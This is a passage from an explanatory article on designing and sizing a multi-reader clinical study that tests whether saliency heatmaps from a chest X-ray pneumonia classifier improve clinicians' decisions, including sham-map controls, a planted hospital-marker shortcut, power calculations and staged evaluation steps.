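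3. AI plus pixel-level map: Integrated Gradients scores every pixel, and the software colours the highest-scoring 10%.
4. AI plus region-based map: XRAI groups the same scores into segments, and the software colours the highest-ranked segments until they cover 10% of the film.
5. AI plus sham map: the reader sees a map that the software computed for another patient.
6. AI plus expert region: the reader sees an area that radiologists outlined by hand.

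The two real maps cover the same area because a larger patch of colour might be more persuasive whatever its form. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a guidance document on testing software that marks possible abnormalities, lists the size, shape and boundary of a mark among the factors that may affect clinicians' performance. The guidance is not binding and does not cover software that makes diagnoses, but most of its advice on reader studies applies to both. Its usual control is reading without the software, so isolating the map's effect takes more comparisons:

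| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| AI only and unaided | The effect of the AI's answer |
| Pixel-level map and AI only | The usefulness of the pixel-level map |
| Region-based map and AI only | The usefulness of the region-based map |
| Region-based map and pixel-level map | The effect of the display form |
| Sham map and AI only | Mere persuasion, the effect of showing any map at all |
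| Real maps and sham map | The value of what the map shows about this particular film |
| Expert region and AI only | The value of pointing to a well-chosen place |

Suppose the two real maps and the sham map all raise accuracy by 3 percentage points when the AI is right and lower it by 5 when the AI is wrong. The real maps would then be working by making clinicians more likely to accept the AI's answer, and making the maps more faithful would probably not help. If the expert region improved decisions but neither real map did, the problem would probably be where the software puts the colour. If even the expert region made no difference, a better saliency method would be unlikely to help with this task.

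A sham map has to look real. A map from a network with scrambled weights contains nothing the network learned, but it may look so odd that readers notice. A map from another patient is harder to spot if the classifier gave both patients the same answer with similar confidence. Half of the sham maps should be pixel-level and half region-based, so that researchers can compare them with the average of the two real arms. Some maps from other patients will fall on the right part of the lung by chance, and the researchers should report how many. The sham control is worth including because, in the experiment with fake hotel reviews, highlighting random words produced most of the benefit of a real heatmap.

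The expert region is hard to draw when the AI reports pneumonia in a healthy chest, because there is no pneumonia to outline and an unmarked film would reveal to readers that the AI was wrong. So that every film has a mark, two radiologists who are not readers in the study could look at each film and the AI's answer, without knowing the true diagnosis, and outline the area they would check before accepting that answer.

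### Films with right and wrong advice

Readers look at each X-ray and record whether the patient has pneumonia, yes or no. Each patient also had a CT scan within a day of the X-ray, so the true diagnosis doesn't depend on the X-ray alone. As the FDA recommends, the clinicians who establish the true diagnosis don't serve as readers.

| AI's answer | Films | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 144 | 60 films with pneumonia and 84 without |
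| Right because of a hospital marker | 24 | Pneumonia |
| Wrong | 24 | Pneumonia that the AI missed |
| Wrong | 24 | Another condition that the AI called pneumonia, such as a partly collapsed lung |
| Wrong because of a hospital marker | 24 | No pneumonia |

The study should use errors the classifier made itself. Xu and colleagues left their model's outputs unchanged and chose images so that each layperson saw a fixed number of errors. If researchers alter the outputs, participants may be able to detect the change from the maps, as could have happened in the mammography experiment.

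The researchers plant the shortcut by adding a small hospital marker to most of the pneumonia films in the training set and to a few of the others. They then check that erasing the marker from each marked test film reverses the classifier's answer. The classifier is right on half of the marked test films, so readers can't tell from the marker alone whether to trust it. The researchers also use that half to test whether a faithful map can do harm, since a doctor who sees the marker highlighted might reject a correct diagnosis of pneumonia.

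The AI is wrong on 30% of these films, which would be a poor record in a hospital. The FDA advises against choosing extra cases based on how the software performs on them, and doing so would distort a study of a product's overall benefit. Here, the researchers need the errors because they estimate clinicians' accuracy separately for right and wrong advice. They can then weight the two results by how often the AI is right in a particular hospital.

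That calculation assumes readers treat wrong advice the same way no matter how often they see it, but frequent errors may make them suspicious. The FDA describes a similar problem, context bias, in which readers change how they read because a test contains more disease than they normally see. The researchers give readers no feedback on the test films to limit the effect. They should also report whether the maps' effects change between the first films and the last.

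### Readers and procedure

The study has 72 readers from several hospitals: 36 radiologists and 36 emergency or general physicians. Half of each group have less than five years of experience. The FDA warns that a few readers with similar training, such as colleagues from one clinic, may not represent the people who will use the software.

The researchers divide the films into six sets of 40, each with the same mixture of cases, and the readers into six groups of 12. The first group reads set 1 unaided, set 2 with the AI only, set 3 with the pixel-level map, and so on. For the second group, the arms shift by one set, so it reads set 1 with the AI only and set 2 with the pixel-level map. In this arrangement, called a Latin square, each reader works in all six arms and sees each film once, and each film appears in all six arms. The order of the arms varies between readers to balance the effects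 of practice and fatigue. At 40 seconds a film, a set takes about 27 minutes.

This design needs no washout period because no reader sees the same film twice. A team with only 24 readers could have each reader return until they had read every film in every arm. The FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions when readers see the same cases again, so six sessions would take at least 20 weeks.

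Half of the readers, chosen at random, record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output, and the other half see the output from the start. Xu and colleagues report that when the AI's advice was wrong, outcomes were worse if people saw it first, so a result from one order might not hold for the other. Each reader uses the same order in all the aided arms.

Readers who answer first also get a second look in the unaided arm, to match the extra time they have in the aided arms. They might still be careless with a first answer if they know help is coming. That would exaggerate the benefit of the AI but not of the map, since all the aided arms begin the same way.

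All readers receive the same training on practice films that are not in the test. They learn to use the confidence scale and to interpret a saliency map, and they see an example of a classifier that relied on a hospital marker.

The readers know the arms only as versions A to F. The consent form tells them that some versions may be deliberately uninformative, but they don't learn which until the end. Because the versions have separate names, a reader who decides that version E is nonsense should be less likely to lose faith in the others. As a check, the researchers can compare only the first set each reader completed, before one version could affect the response to another. This leaves 480 readings per arm, enough to detect only a large difference. At the end, readers guess which version was the sham. The statisticians work with coded arms until they have finished the main analysis.

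The researchers publish the full plan in advance, which no team did in the 42 papers that Babakov and colleagues surveyed. The plan includes the hypotheses, endpoints, success criteria, and reasons for the number of readers and cases, all of which the FDA also asks for.

### What to measure

The main endpoints are clinicians' accuracy on films where the AI's advice is right and, separately, on films where it is wrong. For detection software, the FDA recommends including a measure based on the ROC curve in the primary analysis. That measure would be a sensible addition here, but it combines both kinds of film, so gains from right advice could hide the harm done by a map that persuades clinicians to follow wrong advice.

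The secondary endpoints are reading time, calibration and harm-weighted errors. One way to score calibration is to square the gap between a reader's confidence and 100% if she was right, or 0% if she was wrong, and then average the results. A reader who is 90% sure scores 0.01 if she is right and 0.81 if she is wrong, so a lower average is better.

Clinicians should agree on the harm weights before anyone sees the results, for example by deciding how many false alarms would be as bad as one missed pneumonia.

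For every film and map, the researchers also record mask agreement (hit or miss, IoU and the share of heat in the expert mask) and faithfulness (deletion scores with at least two fills). For marked films, they add the share of heat on the marker. They can then test whether maps with higher scores produce larger gains over the AI's answer alone. They should analyse cases where the AI's advice was right separately from cases where it was wrong, because opposite effects would cancel out in an average.

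Twelve readers see each film in each arm, many more than the minimum of two in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment with photographs. The estimated gain for a single film would still be imprecise, with a standard error of about 18 percentage points if accuracy is near 75%. If the true gains have a standard deviation of 10 points between films, this imprecision would reduce a true correlation of 0.5 between faithfulness and benefit to about 0.25 in the data. The study would probably detect that correlation among the 168 films with right advice, but it would have only slightly more than a 50% chance of doing so among the 72 films with wrong advice.

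### How many readings are enough

If every reading were independent, the number needed per arm to detect a rise from p₁ to p₂ would be

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 comes from requiring significance at the 5% level and 80% power, which is an 80% chance of a significant result if the rise is real. The neurosurgeons' accuracy was 87.7% without the map and 88.5% with it. For a rise of that size, the formula gives about 25,700 readings per arm. For a rise from 87.7% to 90.7%, it gives about 1,700. The neurosurgeon study had 875 readings per condition (35 surgeons and 25 cases), so on this calculation it had only about an 8% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.8 points.

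Pairing lowers these numbers. If the same reader judges the same film with and without the map, her skill and the film's difficulty affect both answers, so only the films on which her two answers differ provide evidence about the map. The formula becomes

n = 7.85 × (D − d²) ÷ d²

where d is the rise in accuracy and D is the fraction of pairs in which one answer is right and the other wrong. These are the results if D is 11%:

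| Rise in accuracy | Independent readings per arm | Pairs of readings |
|---|---|---|
| 87.7% to 88.5% | 25,700 | 13,500 |
| 87.7% to 90.7% | 1,700 | 950 |

Clustering increases the required sample size further. The neurosurgeons' 875 readings were not independent, because each surgeon contributed 25 of them and each case 35. A misleading map for one case could affect all 35 readings of that case. The FDA therefore recommends a multi-reader multi-case analysis, with confidence intervals that allow for variation among both readers and cases. The analysis treats both as samples from larger populations, to find out whether the result would hold for new readers and cases.

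When every reader judges every case with and without the map, the variance of the map's estimated effect is approximately

σ_R²/R + σ_C²/C + σ_E²/(R × C)

R is the number of readers and C the number of cases. The map's true effect has a standard deviation of σ_R between readers and σ_C between cases, and σ_E covers the remaining variation. Adding readers reduces the first and last terms, but only adding cases reduces the middle one.

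Suppose the map's effect has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between readers and 10 between cases, and D is still 11%. Detecting a gain of 3 points with 35 readers would then take 144 cases, or 5,040 pairs of readings instead of 950. A study with only 25 cases could not reach 80% power however many readers it had, because variation between cases would still make the estimate too imprecise.

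In their review, Ud Din and colleagues stop marking a study down for size once it has 20 clinicians, a limit they call somewhat arbitrary. But on the same assumptions, 20 clinicians who each read 25 cases could reliably detect a gain only if it was about 7 points or more.

If a fifth of the cases carry wrong advice, only 175 of the 875 readings in each arm involve it. With a baseline accuracy of 60% on those cases, the study could reliably detect only a change of about 14 points or more, even if the readings were independent. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% would take about 1,470 readings with wrong advice per arm, or about 7,300 readings per arm overall.

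Measuring overall accuracy would be even less efficient. If readers are right on 94.6% of the cases with right advice and 60% of the cases with wrong advice, their overall accuracy is 87.7%. A map that raises the 60% to 65% and changes nothing else raises overall accuracy by only 1 point, and detecting that difference would take about 16,300 independent readings per arm.

The six-arm study would produce 2,880 readings per arm, of which 864 would have wrong advice. Its Latin square compares different readers on the same film, so the last term of the variance is larger than with full pairing. Suppose that on wrong advice the map's effect has a standard deviation of 5 points between readers and 15 between films, and a single reading has a leftover variance of 0.18. The calculation for the 72 readers and 72 films is

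0.05²/72 + 0.15²/72 + 2 × 0.18/864 = 0.00076

The standard error would be 2.8 percentage points, so the study could detect a change in accuracy of about 8 points when the AI's advice is wrong. Accuracy varies less when the advice is right, so the study could probably detect a change of 2 or 3 points there. In the mammography experiment, over-reliance fell by 18 points with heatmaps, which suggests that an effect on wrong advice could be large enough to detect. To detect a change of 5 points, the researchers would have to double the number of both readers and films, so they would need four times as many readings.

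Comparing each of the two maps with the AI-only arm on two endpoints gives four main comparisons. Dividing the 5% significance level among them would raise the smallest detectable change on wrong advice from about 8 points to about 9. Comparing the two maps with each other would need its own share of the 5%, unless the researchers labeled that comparison secondary. Results for radiologists alone would be less precise, with a smallest detectable change of about 10 points.

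The statisticians could analyse the answers with a mixed-effects logistic regression, which estimates the odds of a right answer in each arm. The model should let the map's effect vary between readers and between films. If only baseline accuracy could vary, the confidence intervals would usually be too narrow.

### From a metric to a hospital

A team shouldn't begin with 72 readers. Cheaper tests can eliminate poor maps first, and each step needs a rule for stopping.

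| Step | Participants | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness tests | None | The map does no better than a random ranking with two different fills, or highlights a planted marker no more than it does for a control network |
| Comprehension test | 24 clinicians | After training, fewer than 80% can explain what the map shows, or they cannot tell which answers depended on the marker |
| Six-arm reader study | 72 clinicians | Neither real map is better than both the AI's answer alone and the sham map, or accuracy on wrong advice falls by more than an agreed limit |
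| Small live study | One or two departments | The map contributes to unsafe decisions, delays care, or goes largely unopened |
| Randomised hospital trial | Several hospitals | A planned interim analysis finds harm, or shows that a worthwhile benefit is very unlikely |

The limits in the table are judgements. Lago and colleagues say developers must define and justify any pass marks separately for each application, because some tasks may depend more on consistency and others on fidelity.

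This sequence omits the plausibility test that their framework requires maps to pass. That test could reject a map for exposing the hospital marker. It would also let only maps with good mask agreement into the reader study, leaving too little variation to test whether mask agreement predicts benefit.

In the comprehension test, clinicians answer questions with right and wrong answers. For example, they might look at a map and predict whether the classifier would still report pneumonia if someone covered the marker. The same clinicians can read one set of films unaided and another with the AI's answer. If they already get nearly everything right with the answer alone, the team can stop.

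*Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, a 2026 review, supports bringing clinicians in before a model has proved accurate. It recommends recording how they check, override or act on the model's advice.

*Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) provides a 27-item checklist, DECIDE-AI, for the small live study. It covers studies in which the AI can affect real patients' care for the first time. A comparison group is optional because such studies are usually too small to show that a system works. Their purpose is to find safety problems and learn how people use the system. The developers may still change the system between rounds if they report the changes.

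DECIDE-AI has no item on interpretability, partly because the experts who wrote the checklist knew of no generally accepted way to measure it. Some also argued that an AI's clinical value may not depend on interpretability. A hospital could therefore follow the whole checklist and learn little about the heatmap. The team would also have to record which heatmaps clinicians opened, how long they kept them open, and whether they then changed a decision.

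In the randomised trial, every clinician sees the AI's answer, and the hospitals switch the map on or off. It may be better to switch it for whole departments than for individual patients, because doctors might apply what they had learned from the maps to patients without one. Each department would have the map on or off for several weeks at a time, in random order, but clustering by department increases the number of patients the trial needs. Detecting a 1-point gain in accuracy can take more than 16,000 independent readings per arm, so a hospital trial makes sense only if the reader study found a fairly large benefit. The trial should also measure what happens to patients, such as how soon those with pneumonia get the right treatment.

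*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020), known as CONSORT-AI, adds 14 items to the standard checklist for randomised trials. Researchers have to state which version of the algorithm they used, what its output was and how that output contributed to decisions. The guideline includes saliency maps among the possible outputs, but its glossary treats "class activation map", "saliency map" and "heatmap" as the same thing. A useful report would therefore name the exact method, the threshold and the colour scale. A trial comparing the AI and its map with usual care could satisfy the checklist without showing whether the map contributed anything.

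### Whether every new method needs this

The readings are affordable. At 40 seconds each, 17,280 of them take 192 hours, or about $38,000 at an assumed fee of $200 an hour. Finding suitable films, confirming the diagnoses and drawing the outlines would add a good deal to that, and developers could object to the total cost. Recruitment may be harder still, as it was for Sümer and colleagues, although the ChestAId experiment included about three times as many physicians as this design needs.

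The objection is much stronger if it concerns every combination of saliency method, classifier and disease. Researchers can't run thousands of six-arm studies, and a result for pneumonia on chest X-rays might not hold for tumours on MRI.

Later studies could be much smaller. The FDA accepts that researchers testing a new kind of mark without retraining the algorithm may be able to reuse the same cases with new readers who don't know the earlier results. A new saliency map for the same classifier fits that description. A follow-up could keep the 240 films and use three arms: the AI's answer alone, the best existing map and the new one. Thirty-six readers would then produce as many readings per arm as 72 did in the original study.

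The films could not be reused indefinitely, because developers might gradually adjust their maps to suit them. For repeated use of a test set, the FDA recommends a small fixed limit on how often each case appears, a log of everyone who has had access, and a barrier between the test data and the developers.

If the recorded faithfulness scores predicted the benefit to readers in several six-arm studies, developers could use such scores to choose between similar maps for similar tasks without running another reader study. If they didn't, developers would still need reader studies to support any claim that a map improves decisions. A company that can't afford the study can sell the classifier without a map, which also saves readers the time spent looking at one.
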